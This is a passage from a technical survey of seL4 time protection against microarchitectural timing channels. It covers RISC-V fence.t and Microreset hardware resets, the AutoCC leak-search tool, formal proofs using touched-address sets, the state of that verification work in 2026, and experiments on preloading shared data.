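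The shared page in the two-partition example doesn't fit strict colouring. Ge and colleagues suggest giving shared memory its own colour. The partitions could still affect each other through that part of the cache unless they accessed the page deterministically, which a Trojan can't be expected to do.

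## Processor changes that let the kernel clear hidden state

Time protection requires the kernel to reset everything inside the core at every partition switch, but the kernel can reset only what the processor allows. On Haswell, it could not reset the prefetchers, and a leak remained.

Better software can't solve the timing-channel problem, because an instruction set defines what each instruction computes but not how long it takes. *Towards Full Time Protection of an Open-Source, Out-of-Order RISC-V Core* (Wistoff, Heiser and Benini, 2023) gives this as the reason modern instruction sets can't address timing channels. A manufacturer can add a new predictor to its next chip without documenting it, since every program will still compute the same results. The kernel then has to clear the predictor's state too, but its developers may not know the predictor exists.

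### What the kernel needs from the hardware

An instruction set is in effect a contract between the people who build processors and the people who program them. The seL4 researchers want to extend this contract so that the kernel can either divide or reset all the state that partitions share. Page colouring already divides the large caches outside the core. For the state inside it, *Systematic Prevention of On-Core Timing Channels by Full Temporal Partitioning* sets out two requirements:

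- Software can reset all hidden state that depends on earlier execution and may affect later timing.
- The duration of a partition switch, including the reset, does not depend on earlier execution. If the reset has a known worst case, padding can achieve this.

The contract doesn't have to mention caches or branch predictors, or specify how long a cache miss takes, so manufacturers could keep their designs secret as long as the reset cleared all the hidden state. The two requirements apply only to partitions that take turns on a core and don't cover signals sent through power draw or temperature.

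### What software flushing achieved

RISC-V is an open instruction set that anyone may implement and extend, so researchers can test such changes on a real design. In *Prevention of Microarchitectural Covert Channels on an Open-Source 64-bit RISC-V Core* (2020), Wistoff, Schneider and colleagues used Ariane, a core from ETH Zurich now called CVA6. It is fairly simple, with no prefetchers, and it executes instructions in program order. They ran it at 50 MHz on an FPGA, a chip that engineers can configure to behave like a new design. The core ran an experimental, unverified version of seL4 with time protection.

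A Trojan and a spy took turns on the core and tried five channels: the first-level data and instruction caches, the TLB, the branch target buffer and the branch history buffer. Page colouring divided the second-level cache between them, so any leak had to come from inside the core. Without further protection, each channel carried between 0.4 and 3.8 bits per input, about as much as on Intel's far more complex processors. With one-millisecond time slices, the data cache alone leaked 833 bits per second, enough to reveal a 1,024-bit key in just over a second.

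RISC-V had no standard instruction for flushing a cache at the time, so the kernel had to use a buffer to displace the old contents, as on Haswell. One pass over the buffer reduced the data cache leak only from 1,667 to 1,472 millibits, and two passes reduced it to 516.

The method works badly because this cache chooses pseudo-randomly which line to replace. Each set holds eight lines, so if the choice were truly random, an old line would survive the arrival of eight new ones about a third of the time.

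Flushing twice was also slow. It raised the time to send a message between two processes with cold caches from 1,180 cycles to 51,877, and it only partly defended against one of five channels.

### The first version of fence.t

Wistoff and colleagues then added an instruction, fence.t ("temporal fence"), that clears hidden state inside the core. The kernel executes it when switching partitions. A 20-bit field in the instruction selects which components to clear.

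The first attempt emptied the caches, the TLB and the branch target buffer by marking every entry as invalid. It also reset the counters in the branch history buffer. The data cache leak fell to 10.4 millibits, which was still above the noise bound of 6.0, so some of the leak was real.

The remaining leak came from state that only helps to manage the caches. The cache uses a small pseudo-random generator to choose which line to replace. The Trojan's cache misses advance this generator, so even an empty cache can behave differently afterwards. Two other components also kept a history: the arbiter that decides whose memory access goes first, and the record that the TLB uses to choose which entry to replace. Once fence.t cleared all of this state as well, all five results fell below their noise bounds.

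The improved instruction added about 320 cycles to a message. Wistoff, Schneider and colleagues (2021) put the overhead at 0.032% for a 1 GHz processor that switches 1,000 times per second. *Microarchitectural Timing Channels and their Prevention*, the paper version of that work, also estimated the area of a manufactured chip. Any change in area from the instruction was too small to distinguish from variation in the design software's output.

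### Clearing everything by default

This approach still relies on engineers to think of every component that might leak. *Systematic Prevention of On-Core Timing Channels by Full Temporal Partitioning* compares three variants of fence.t, the last of which avoids the problem:

- The basic flush clears the caches, the TLBs and the branch predictor.
- The full flush also clears the secondary state that the researchers had identified by hand.
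- Microreset clears all the state in the core except what engineers have explicitly marked as architectural, meaning state that the instruction set defines, such as the registers.

If an engineer forgets a component under either flush, it may leak information without anyone noticing. Under Microreset, a forgotten register loses its contents and programs stop working, which is much easier to notice.

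Microreset takes six steps:

1. Save the address of the next instruction.
2. Write modified cache lines back to memory.
3. Wait for outstanding memory transactions to finish.
4. Overwrite memory blocks that have no reset input, such as those in the caches, line by line.
5. Reset every flip-flop (a circuit that stores one bit) that holds hidden state.
6. Continue from the saved address.

On CVA6, the researchers had to exclude only the integer and floating-point registers, the control registers and the circuit that runs the reset itself.

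The table gives the leaks in millibits per input for a core with a write-through data cache, which passes every write on immediately. Noise bounds are in brackets, and results above them are in bold:

| Hardware | No defence | Basic flush | Full flush | Microreset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data cache | **1,629 (0.5)** | **10.7 (1.6)** | **248.4 (10.0)** | 21.9 (27.8) |
| Instruction cache | **1,891 (0.5)** | **9.5 (1.4)** | 33.4 (42.0) | 42.0 (42.5) |
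| Data TLB | **378 (0.1)** | 1.7 (4.4) | 4.8 (5.7) | 4.3 (7.9) |
| Branch target buffer | **3,611 (0.1)** | 54.8 (134.4) | 84.2 (156.5) | 137.6 (161.7) |
| Branch history buffer | **3,933 (0.4)** | 137.4 (160.5) | **161.0 (160.0)** | 0 (0) |

The full flush was worse than the basic flush at preventing leaks through the data cache, although it cleared more state. Whether the leak appeared depended on the hardware's initial state. In simulation, the researchers found that the flush signal reached different components at different times, so a component that had not yet been cleared could pass old information to one that had. Microreset holds its signal for 16 cycles so that it reaches every component.

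The evidence that Microreset closes all the channels is good, but not as strong as the researchers' conclusion that it does so reliably. On a second version of the core, with a write-back cache, the instruction cache result was 13.5 millibits, just above the bound of 13.4. This counts as a leak by the researchers' own rule, though one such result in ten tests could easily be chance. A bigger problem is that some bounds are high enough to hide serious leaks. The branch target buffer test could have missed a leak of 160 millibits per input, which at 500 inputs per second would reveal a 512-bit key in under seven seconds. The stronger argument for Microreset is that its design leaves little hidden state that could leak.

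### The time a reset takes

A write-back cache keeps modified lines until it has to write them to memory, so the time a flush takes is again a channel. Without padding, the new instruction made the leak worse, because this channel carried nearly 8 bits per input, the most the experiment could transmit.

The researchers therefore added a register called cspad. The fence finishes only after the number of cycles set in this register has passed since the timer interrupt. In the worst case they measured, the kernel took 3,077 cycles to reach the fence, the cache took 18,646 to write back its lines, and the last two stages took 16 each. They rounded the total of 21,755 up to 22,000, and the visible dependence on the Trojan disappeared.

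These figures were measured and have not been proved to be limits. The kernel's share is mostly resetting the timer, scheduling and switching threads. It doesn't seem to allow for a long system call still running when the tick arrives, so a complete system would need more padding.

The next table shows how long a switch took, in cycles:

| Defence | Write-through cache | Write-back cache |
|---|---|---|
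| None, caches cold | 1,243 | 1,827 |
| Software flush | 40,650 | 41,152 |
| Basic flush, padded | 4,073 | 22,402 |
| Microreset, padded | 4,125 | 22,450 |

Microreset takes hardly any longer than the basic flush, because the core clears most components in parallel. Writing back the data cache accounts for most of the time on the write-back core. At 1 GHz and 1,000 switches per second, the overhead is about 2.1% with a write-back cache and 0.3% with a write-through one. With the 10-millisecond time slices that Ge and colleagues used, the overhead would be a tenth as large.

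The changes enlarge the core by 0.4%. *Systematic Prevention* also gives a figure of 0.13%, which matches the share of the fence's controller alone.

### Cores that execute instructions out of order

Fast processors start instructions when they are ready rather than strictly in program order, and they have many more physical registers than the instruction set defines. A constantly changing mapping records which physical register currently stands for each register in the instruction set. The same register bank therefore holds both values that a program needs and leftovers from earlier execution. Microreset depends on separating the two, so the hardware can't simply exclude the whole bank from the reset.

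In *fence.t.s*, Wistoff, Heiser and Benini (2024) solved this by having the kernel save the values that must survive, so that the hardware can clear the mixed state along with everything else. They tested the method on the OpenC910, a commercial RISC-V core whose design the Chinese company T-Head has published. According to Wistoff's slides (2024), this core already had most of the mechanisms it needed. The researchers added one instruction, ff.clr, for the rest.

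With the switch padded to 15,000 cycles, test programs ran 1.0% slower on average, and none slowed by as much as 1.6%. The core's area didn't change noticeably. These results show that a full reset can be practical beyond small research processors, although they cover only one core.

### Searching a design for leaks

Each of these experiments tests only one Trojan and one spy. In *AutoCC* (2023), Orenes-Vera, Yun and colleagues, including Wistoff and Heiser, describe a tool that instead searches a circuit's source code for leaks.

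AutoCC creates two copies of the design and runs them side by side in a formal verification tool:

1. Before the partition switch, each copy may receive any legal inputs, so the two can run completely different victims.
2. At the end of the switch, both copies must have the same architectural state and must have finished any flush.
3. After the switch, both receive identical inputs. The tool searches for a case where their outputs differ in any clock cycle.

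Since the copies now have the same registers and the same inputs, any difference between them must come from hidden state that survived the switch. This method compares two runs, as the confidentiality proof does, but it compares runs of a circuit and is precise to the clock cycle. Engineers don't have to guess which components might leak. When the tool finds a difference, it produces a short trace showing how the victim left the information behind and how the spy recovered it.

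Orenes-Vera and colleagues tried it on two RISC-V cores and two accelerators, which are circuits for specialised tasks:

| Design | Problem found | Trace length (cycles) | Search time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vscale, a small core | An interrupt late in the pipeline stalls it | 9 | Under 10 minutes |
| CVA6 | Invalid data in the instruction cache affects the next instruction address | 76 | Under 30 minutes |
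| CVA6 | The page-table lookup circuit enters a wrong state | 80 | Under 6 hours |
| CVA6 | A page-table lookup leaves valid data in the cache after a flush | 80 | Under 6 hours |
| MAPLE, a memory accelerator | The spy learns whether the TLB was off | 21 | Under 30 minutes |
| MAPLE | The spy learns the value of a configuration register | 23 | Under 3 hours |
| An encryption accelerator | A request is still in progress during the switch | 42 | Under 1 minute |

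Some of these are ordinary hardware bugs as well as possible leaks. The researchers fixed the problems in CVA6 and MAPLE, reran the tool to check that the traces were gone, and contributed the fixes to both projects.

Measuring a leak on running hardware gives its size but often leaves its cause unclear, as with the leak through Intel's instruction cache. AutoCC identifies the cause. It does not measure how many bits per second an attacker could obtain, and some of its traces may be impossible to exploit under a particular operating system.

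The tool can't always prove that a design has no leaks. It searches every execution up to a certain length, and the work grows exponentially with that length and with the size of the design. If it finds nothing within 80 cycles, a leak that takes 81 may still exist. Engineers can reduce the work by shrinking the caches or checking one module at a time, but checking modules separately produces more false alarms. By default, the tool assumes that the flush ends in the same cycle in both copies, so it can't detect a leak through the length of the flush unless users compare the copies from the start of the flush.

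### Labelling state instead of clearing it

An alternative is to tell the hardware which partition is running. Each cache line or predictor entry is then labeled with the identifier of the partition that created it, and other partitions can't use it. Many TLBs already label their entries by address space, so the kernel doesn't need to flush them at every switch.

To close a timing channel, hardware that labels data by partition must also reserve space for each partition or clear the space when another partition takes it over. Otherwise, partition 2's data can evict partition 1's, and a spy in partition 1 will notice the extra misses.

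In *Under the dome* (2021), Escouteloup, Lashermes and colleagues proposed a RISC-V extension along these lines, which allocates hardware resources to security domains. *Systematic Prevention* points out that they tested it without an operating system, on an embedded core built to reproduce known weaknesses. Their evidence is therefore less complete than the evidence for fence.t, but that doesn't count against the idea.

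With reserved space, a partition's data would still be in the cache at its next turn, and the processor could avoid the write-back that takes up most of the fence's time. Reserved space could also protect partitions that run as hyperthreads, which a fence can't do because there is no switch between them.

The main drawback of dividing the structures inside a core is that it would slow every program down, even when only one partition had work to do. These structures are small, and a single program normally makes good use of all of them. Hardware also supports a limited number of identifiers, and reusing one for a new partition requires clearing the old entries first. Designers would also have to label or divide all state by hand, including obscure pieces such as the pseudo-random generator that undermined the first fence.t. For partitions that take turns, Microreset looks like the safer choice.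 A processor could also combine the two approaches, and the larger caches outside the core have to be divided in any case.

### Standards, proofs and products

Adding an instruction to one research core doesn't change the RISC-V instruction set that other processors implement. RISC-V International, which maintains that instruction set, first set up a group to study side channels in general. That group's charter lists both "microarchitectural purges" and "microstructure tagging" as solutions of interest. The Timing Fences Task Group followed with a narrower goal, which RISC-V International describes as a small extension, possibly only one or two instructions, along with a prototype core, a formal model and tests for common covert channels.

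The group voted six to one for its charter, with one abstention, after a discussion that included why alternatives to fences were out of scope. RISC-V International's *Timing Fences Home* lists Ronan Lashermes, who co-authored the rival design, as the group's acting chair and Wistoff as vice-chair.

By February 2025 the group had a draft extension, Zifencetime, with an instruction named FENCE.TIME. RISC-V International's *2025-02-11 Ordinary Meeting Notes* (2025) record a decision to ask the architecture reviewers for feedback. Little progress has been visible since then. RISC-V International's *RISC-V Tech Journal* mentions a January 2026 call for candidates to lead the group, and the extension does not appear to have been ratified. RISC-V International's *RISC-V Specs Under Development* describes six stages for a new specification, including a freeze and a 30-day public review.

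Formal verification of the hardware is also unfinished. It is part of PISTIs-V, a project to build an embedded system on seL4 and RISC-V with proofs that cover both hardware and software. The German Cyberagentur, which funds cybersecurity research, lists the project as running from September 2024 to September 2027. According to Trustworthy Systems' project page, *PISTIs-V*, the Munich company PlanV is responsible for all the hardware verification. In mid-2026, the page still described PlanV's verification of the fence.t implementation as future work.

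Such a proof would be much stronger evidence than the measurements, because it could cover every victim and every spy. But it would apply only to the design PlanV verified, so another manufacturer's version of the same instruction would need its own proof.

No commercial processor appears to offer a complete equivalent of fence.t yet. Arm's flush instructions and Intel's branch prediction controls each reset part of a core. The OpenC910 came close but still needed the researchers' extra instruction. Anyone who wants the full reset has to modify a processor design.

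## The unfinished proof that timing leaks are prevented

Even on a processor with a full reset, measurements can only show that particular Trojans failed to leak data to particular spies. A proof could cover every Trojan and spy, as the confidentiality proof does for stored state. In 2011 the seL4 researchers considered such a proof infeasible, according to *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels*. Manufacturers don't specify how hidden state affects speed, and it can change the time some instructions take by orders of magnitude.

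Eight years later, Heiser and colleagues argued that a proof needs to specify only which state an operation's duration depends on, not how long the operation takes.

### Turning time into storage

In this approach, the duration of each step is a deterministic function f of the hidden state. The same hidden state always gives the same duration, but nobody has to work out what f is.

Consider two runs that differ only in the key held by partition 2, and suppose that partition 1 is just starting its time slice. Let h be all the hidden state that can affect partition 1's speed, and let c be the value of the clock. After partition 1's first instruction, the clock shows

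c + f(h).

If h and c are the same in both runs, then c + f(h) is also the same, whatever f is. So a spy in partition 1 gets the same clock reading for both keys. The same argument applies to each later instruction until the slice ends.

How long an instruction takes now depends on whether h and c match, which is a question about stored values. The kernel can make them match through time protection. Partition 2 can't change the parts of the cache that belong to partition 1, the flush gives the state inside the core a fixed value, and padding gives the clock a fixed value. These are ordinary statements about what the kernel does, so existing proof methods can handle them.

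In *seL4 Research Update*, Heiser (2022) models even the clock very simply, as a counter that never goes down. The kernel can add a constant to a clock value and compare two values. Padding is correct if the waiting loop ends as soon as the counter reaches the target value.

Heiser and colleagues sketched the proof by going through everything that can happen while partition 1 runs:

- **An ordinary instruction.** Its duration depends on the cache entries for the instruction itself and for any data it uses. If it causes no fault, all those addresses belong to partition 1, so no other partition can have affected the entries.
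- **A system call or exception.** The kernel runs partition 1's own copy of the kernel code and uses partition 1's data. It may also use a little global data, which must be in the same cache state whatever partition 2 did.
- **A timer tick.** The kernel switches partitions, and padding makes the duration of the switch constant.

### How well the argument holds up

The logic is sound, but it relies on three assumptions about hardware: the processor has mechanisms to divide or reset hidden state, these mechanisms work, and together they cover all the hidden state that affects speed.

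The third assumption is the hardest to check. The first version of fence.t, the RISC-V instruction that clears hidden state, did not reset a pseudo-random generator in the cache. A proof that assumed the instruction worked would still have succeeded, because h would have matched in the model, but on the real core h would have differed and the data cache would have leaked information. People therefore still need to examine the hardware, but the argument lets them do so separately from the kernel.

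Heiser and colleagues also called storage channels a "solved problem" and were too optimistic in expecting timing channels to become one too. Researchers who tried to formalize the connection found that the order in which the kernel accesses memory matters, as well as which addresses it accesses. Two runs can read the same addresses in different orders and leave different data in the cache. seL4's existing proofs don't track that order.

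In 2020, Heiser, Murray and Klein predicted in *Towards Provable Timing-Channel Prevention* that the kernel's global data would probably be the hardest part to verify. They planned to load this data into the cache at every switch, but later work found this approach infeasible to verify without knowing how the caches choose what to evict.

### A definition that separates messages from caches

Before anyone could prove the absence of timing leaks, somebody had to define it. Sison, Buckley and colleagues, in *Formalising the Prevention of Microarchitectural Timing Channels by Operating Systems*, did this in 2023. They added three things to the usual model of a computer's memory:

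- *Flushable state* is everything that the kernel has to reset, such as the first-level caches, the TLB and the branch predictor. The model treats it all as one lump and assumes that a partition's secrets can end up anywhere in it. The running partition can observe all of it.
- *Partitionable state* covers the larger caches outside the core. A running partition can affect only its own share, plus any part where the kernel's global data competes for space.
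- The *clock* is a number that only the running partition can observe. The other partitions know the current position in the schedule but not the exact time.

The definition used in seL4's confidentiality proof doesn't work for this model, because its policy allows either all information to flow from one partition to another or none. If any information may flow from partition 1 to partition 2, then everything in partition 1 may. Once a partition's contents include its caches, permission to send a message would also permit every leak through those caches.

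Sison and colleagues give the example of a web browser that handles passwords. The browser is allowed to send data only to a trusted encryption program, which passes the encrypted result to an untrusted network driver. If the browser can also affect the encryption program's speed through the cache, that program's timing might leak information from the browser to the driver. The system therefore has to close covert channels even between partitions that are allowed to communicate.

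The new definition replaces the arrow from one partition to another with a more precise policy. For a running partition R and an observer P, let agree(R, P, s, t) mean that states s and t match in everything R may send to P at that moment. The condition is then:

> If same(P, s, t), same(Sched, s, t) and agree(R, P, s, t) hold, then same(P, s′, t′) holds after one step as P observes it.

This has the same form as the original unwinding condition, which required s and t to match in all of R's contents whenever the policy had an arrow from R to P. Now they need to match only in what R is allowed to send P, which might be the contents of one message, and only while R is making the system call that sends it. If R is not allowed to send P anything, agree is true for every pair of states, so P must end up the same whatever R contained.

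The phrase "as P observes it" is needed because partitions are allowed to see different events. Suppose R prepares and sends a message to P, then does the same for Q. P is allowed to learn that its message arrived, but not how many steps R took to prepare it, so all the preparation counts as one step for P. For Q, everything R did before the kernel handled the second message counts as one step, including sending the first message.

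Sison and colleagues proved that a generic operating system meets this definition, in about 7,900 lines of Isabelle. At each switch, their model flushes the relevant state and then waits until

T₀ + w₀ + w₁ + w₂ + w₃,

where T₀ is the time the tick was due. The other terms are upper limits on the delay from handling another interrupt, the flush of the kernel's global data, the flush of the core, and the change of partition. The next partition starts at a time that no earlier partition can influence.

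"Generic" means that the model leaves open which system calls exist, how the kernel handles interrupts and which processor it runs on. To apply the theorem to a real kernel, someone must prove that each system call sends information only as the policy allows. They must also establish that the hardware features work and find limits for all the durations. To check that the requirements for system calls can be met, Sison and colleagues proved that a small example with two calls for one-way messages meets them.

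### Why nobody can write down the memory trace

*Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels*, also from 2023, addresses how to apply these ideas to seL4. Nobody can know the kernel's exact memory trace, meaning every access to memory in order, so a proof cannot use it to work out what the kernel does to the caches. The compiler may reorder the accesses in the C code, an out-of-order processor may reorder them again, and the cache's rule for evicting data also affects the trace. Manufacturers leave such details unspecified so that they can change them in the next chip. Even if they published everything, the model would be far too complex for a proof.

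The specification for the original confidentiality proof lacked some detail, which Murray and colleagues could add because the C code contained it. But the order in which a processor accesses memory is missing from both the specification and the C code.

Buckley and colleagues therefore replaced the trace with a touched-address set, which over-estimates the addresses the kernel may access while running for one partition. The set can include a whole object when the kernel reads only one of its fields, or every object in a table when the kernel reads only one entry.

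The proof then has to work for every sequence of operations that stays within the set, so it doesn't matter which one happens. If the set is {1, 2}, the processor might read address 1 and then write address 2, or write 2 and read 1 five times, or flush both from the cache.

The one restriction is that the choice of sequence may depend only on hidden state that the running partition can observe, including the exact time. Suppose partition 1 is running with the set {1, 2}, and the processor reads address 1 first if a bit of partition 2's key is 0 and address 2 first if the bit is 1. Every access would be to partition 1's own memory, but the order would reveal the bit. The restriction rules this out by assuming that the hardware doesn't behave this way, which no proof about the kernel could establish.

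The kernel's side of the bargain is the *partition-subset invariant*:

physical addresses of the touched-address set ⊆ physical addresses of the running partition.

The invariant is about physical addresses because they determine which part of a large cache the data goes to. The set can safely include extra addresses as long as they all belong to the running partition.

### An example with eight addresses

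Suppose memory has only eight addresses, numbered 0 to 7, and the cache outside the core has four sets that hold one address each. Address *a* goes to set *a* mod 4. Partition 1 has addresses 0, 1, 4 and 5, which use sets 0 and 1. Partition 2 has addresses 2, 3, 6 and 7, which use sets 2 and 3. The partitions share nothing. (Real colours divide whole pages, but single addresses keep the example small.)

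A Trojan in partition 2 makes a system call that causes the kernel to read one of two objects in a table. The Trojan chooses the object at address 6 if a bit of the key is 0 and the one at address 7 if the bit is 1. The touched-address set is {6, 7} in both cases. Both addresses belong to partition 2, so the invariant holds.

The tick is due at cycle 1,000, and the kernel waits until cycle 1,150 before it starts partition 1:

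| | Key bit is 0 | Key bit is 1 | Why partition 1 can't tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sets 2 and 3 | Address 6 in set 2 | Address 7 in set 3 | None of its addresses use these sets |
| Sets 0 and 1 | Unchanged | Unchanged | There is no difference |
| State inside the core | Traces of address 6 | Traces of address 7 | The kernel flushes it |
| Clock after the flush | 1,060 | 1,090 | The kernel waits until 1,150 |

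Partition 1 therefore starts with the same h and the same c in both runs, so no spy can recover the bit through any timing measurement.

Suppose the table also contains an object at address 5, which belongs to partition 1. The touched-address set becomes {5, 6, 7} and the invariant fails. It should fail, because a Trojan could make the kernel read address 5, which would push address 1 out of set 1. A spy in partition 1 would then detect that reading address 1 had become slow.

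The older proofs might not have caught this. The kernel only reads address 5, so no stored value changes and integrity holds. If the kernel then discards what it read, the original confidentiality theorem can hold too.

An over-estimate can also make the proof fail when nothing leaks. This happens if the table includes address 5 but the kernel never reads it. Somebody then has to make the estimate more precise.

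### Four stages of a switch

The invariant can't apply to a partition switch as a whole, because the kernel starts the switch on behalf of one partition and finishes it on behalf of another. Buckley and colleagues divide the switch into four stages:

1. In the *old clean* stage, the kernel finishes its work for the old partition and touches only that partition's addresses.
2. In the *dirty* stage, it may touch addresses of both partitions, but only in a sequence that depends on nothing except what both already know.
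3. In the *mechanism* stage, it only flushes and pads.
4. In the *new clean* stage, it touches only the new partition's addresses.

The dirty stage is optional, and seL4 no longer needs it. Ge and colleagues' version of time protection copied the kernel's stack from one kernel image to the other at each switch. While preparing the proof, the team realised that the stack always has the same contents at that point, so they removed the copying.

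All of this happens in a separate model alongside seL4's abstract specification. Adding caches to the specification would have disturbed the existing proofs, which by then were well over a million lines long. The separate model follows each step of the specification and records what the step could do to hidden state. It never passes anything back to the specification, so it contains no spy that reads the caches and acts on the result. Buckley and colleagues argue that it doesn't need one, because a spy can't learn secrets from hidden state if the part it can observe contains none.

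### The theorem and its conditions

The main theorem is that the extended model, with hidden state and a clock, satisfies confidentiality if two conditions hold. The kernel's model must satisfy confidentiality with the touched-address set added, and every operation in the system must either obey the partition-subset invariant or be a correct partition switch. Isabelle has checked the theorem, but nobody has yet proved that seL4 meets the conditions.

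Several of them are about the kernel:

- seL4's confidentiality proof must work again with the touched-address set added, and the sets must match in the two runs being compared.
- Every operation must obey the partition-subset invariant.
- The kernel must never access an address outside the predicted set. This has to be true of the C code as well as the specification.
- Every switch must follow the stages above, and the schedule must leave enough time for padding.

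Others are about the hardware:

- The processor must be able to reset all the hidden state inside the core, and the time this takes may depend only on that state.
- The time to access an address in an outer cache may depend only on addresses that compete with it for space.
- Every flush, system call and interrupt must have a known worst-case duration.

The last of these requires its own analysis. In July 2026, Sillitoe, Basit and colleagues presented *Resurrecting seL4's WCET Analysis*, which describes work on redoing the kernel's worst-case timing analysis.

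The theorem also covers only systems with one core, no hyperthreading and no communication between partitions. Even if all the other conditions were met, it would not prove the absence of timing leaks in the two-partition example used for the earlier proofs, because that example's partitions share a page and a notification object.

### A leak through the kernel's code, measured again

The team simplified the kernel while preparing for the proof. Besides removing the stack copy, they made the kernel create copies of itself at boot from a fixed configuration, instead of letting the root task clone kernels later. They also moved the flush earlier in the switch, since everything the kernel touches after the flush belongs to the new partition.

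Buckley and colleagues then checked that separate kernel images still prevented leaks through cached kernel code. They ran seL4 on CVA6, the RISC-V core with fence.t. To send a 1, the Trojan made a particular system call, and to send a 0, it did nothing. The spy made the same system call and timed it, which could reveal whether the Trojan's call had affected the kernel code in the cache.

With a single kernel image, the channel carried 9.6 millibits per input, against a noise bound of 0.1. At 500 inputs per second, the channel would leak a 512-bit key in under two minutes. With separate images, the result was 0.1 millibits, equal to the noise bound. The test used 100,000 samples, enough to detect even a small leak, but it covered only this one pair of programs.

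### Why the first approach broke so many proofs

In the 2023 design, the abstract specification kept a running record of the touched-address set. Each time the kernel looked up an object, the specification added the object's addresses to the record. This caused trouble because every read could now change the record, and many of seL4's existing proofs rely on memory reads changing nothing.

The team expected this problem and built tools to identify functions that changed only the record, and properties that didn't depend on the record, so that it could reuse many old proofs. At the time, the team had made little progress on repairing the refinement proofs.

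The tools weren't enough. In *Where are we with Time Protection?*, a talk at the seL4 Summit in September, Sison (2026) reported that the specification changed the record in more than 125 places. After the team had fixed some of the damage, about 685 breakages remained in the proofs about the abstract specification: roughly 245 in the invariant proofs, 94 in the access-control proofs and 346 in the information-flow proofs. The team had not yet counted the breakages at every lower level.

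The lower levels posed another difficulty because the executable specification and the C code access addresses that the abstract specification doesn't mention, such as those of the pointers that store the capability derivation tree. If partition 2 deletes a capability and the kernel updates one of these pointers in partition 1's memory, the update also affects partition 1's part of the cache.

The new approach replaces the growing record with a fixed set of addresses, so the specification no longer has to note each access. The team wants to prove one invariant, that references to objects never point outside the fixed set. The kernel reaches an object by following a reference, so if the invariant holds, the kernel can't reach an object outside the set.

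Checks on the actual memory accesses now appear only at the C level. The refinement proof has to show that these checks pass whenever the invariant holds. According to the abstract of Sison's talk at the seL4 Summit (2026), this change eliminated the main cause of the breakages.

Two honours students at the University of New South Wales did much of the groundwork. Sai Nair worked on the invariant, and Liang (2025) demonstrated a proof method for the C code on a small part of the kernel in *Refining seL4's Accounting of Touched Addresses for Time Protection*. Liang argued that the method would scale to the rest of the kernel, but this is still an open question. In a June talk, *Clearing roadblocks to Time Protection verification for seL4*, Sison (2026) lists making the checks scale at this level as one of the two tricky parts of the original plan and names refinement as the next step.

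### Five parts, none of them finished

Sison divides the remaining work into five parts. The definition of time protection from 2023 was already complete before the first of them. In September 2026 they stood as follows:

| Part | Goal | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| A | Prove time protection for the abstract specification | In progress. The specification is connected to the 2023 theorem, except that the proof of the new invariant is unfinished |
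| B | Extend the refinement proofs to cover touched addresses | At an early stage, building on Liang's method |
| C | Prove time protection for the C code | No result yet. It depends on parts A and B |
| D | Build communication between partitions that doesn't leak through timing | In progress. Prototypes exist, and a version for new hardware is under way |
| E | Prove that this communication is secure | Still to come |

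Parts A to C cover only partitions that don't communicate. Only part E would provide a proof for systems with one-way connections like those in the two-partition example. Part E needs the more precise policy that Sison and colleagues defined in 2023, because the policy in seL4's existing proofs can't allow a message while forbidding a leak through the cache.

Part C would also cover only the C code. Refinement to the binary preserves what the kernel computes but not the order of its memory accesses. Buckley and colleagues describe a theorem about the C code as the best they can hope to prove soundly at that level.

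All five parts depend on suitable hardware. In *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification*, Sison (2026) writes that the effort relies "entirely on a new hardware–software contract". An experimental RISC-V platform called Cheshire now provides the features that earlier processors lacked: a complete reset of the core, padding in hardware, and an outer cache whose partitions the kernel can resize and flush one at a time.

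A lack of funding has also delayed the work. The Australian Research Council supported it with a three-year grant that began in 2019. When that money ran out, the project went on hold, according to its page on the Trustworthy Systems website. It restarted as part of PISTIs-V, whose funding Cyberagentur announced on 20 January 2025. The researchers had about a year of that funding left when Sison gave the September talk.

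### Could machines write the missing proofs?

Interactive proof takes a lot of skilled labour, and few people know seL4's proofs well enough to change them. Proofcraft is automating the routine parts of this work in a DARPA programme called PROVERS, according to an abstract from the seL4 Summit (2025). One goal is to let people move seL4 to a new board with the same type of processor without a proof expert.

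Language models can already write machine-checked proofs, and they may reduce the effort required much further. The timing proof would be hard for them because it has to compare two runs and fit into a body of interdependent existing proofs.

Still, much of the remaining work looks suitable for a language model. Repairing hundreds of broken proofs is repetitive, and the goal of each repair is already written down. Isabelle rejects any proof that doesn't work, whether a person or a machine wrote it. If the repairs had taken less work in 2024, the team might not have needed to abandon its first approach.

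A model would be less help with the conditions about hardware. Isabelle can't check whether fence.t clears every piece of hidden state in a particular chip, or whether the processor's choice of memory accesses is independent of other partitions' secrets. PlanV's planned verification of the fence.t circuit addresses the first question. It needs a formal description of the circuit, which most manufacturers don't publish.

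## Data shared between partitions: where proof and measurement disagreed

Page colouring gives each partition its own share of the outer cache, so it doesn't work for data that two partitions both use. In 2019 the kernel still had a few kilobytes of such data, and the two-partition example adds a shared page and a notification object. Researchers have tested one remedy three times in six years, and the results appear to contradict each other.

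### The preloading dispute

As a remedy, Ge and colleagues in 2019 made the kernel prefetch its shared data, loading it into the cache at every partition switch. Together with separate kernel images, prefetching reduced the leak through the kernel on Haswell to below their tool's resolution.

In 2023, *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels* concluded that preloading does not put the cache into a known state. When a cache set is full, loading one line evicts another, possibly one that the kernel has just loaded. Whether this happens depends on the cache's eviction policy and on what the previous partition left in the set. Manufacturers rarely specify that policy, and without a specification no sequence of ordinary reads and writes can guarantee a known state. The paper reached this conclusion through formal analysis and did not demonstrate an actual leak by experiment.

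*A Usable System Model for Time Protection* (Sethu, 2025), an undergraduate thesis from the University of New South Wales, describes the experiment. It used Cheshire, the experimental RISC-V platform, whose outer cache has eight lines per set and evicts lines at random. A Trojan and a spy shared a buffer and took turns running without an operating system, to keep noise low. Between turns, the test program preloaded the whole buffer and then cleared the core with fence.t.

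The first buffer had two pages in the Trojan's own colour. Each page puts one line into every set of that colour. Both lines fit in a set that the Trojan has left empty. If the Trojan has filled the set with eight lines of its own, loading the buffer's first line evicts one of them. Loading the second evicts one of the eight lines now in the set, with a 1/8 chance that it is the buffer's first line. The spy therefore takes longer to read the buffer, on average, when the Trojan has been active. The leak was clearly visible over 20,000 rounds.

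Sethu then gave the buffer a colour of its own, so that the programs could affect those cache sets only by using the buffer. A buffer of up to eight pages fits in these sets, so nothing needs to be evicted. Sethu tried nine pages, which puts nine lines into each eight-line set, and saw no leak over 20,000 rounds. But averaging over so many rounds would hide a leak that worked only the first few times, so Sethu emptied the cache before every round, and a weak leak appeared.

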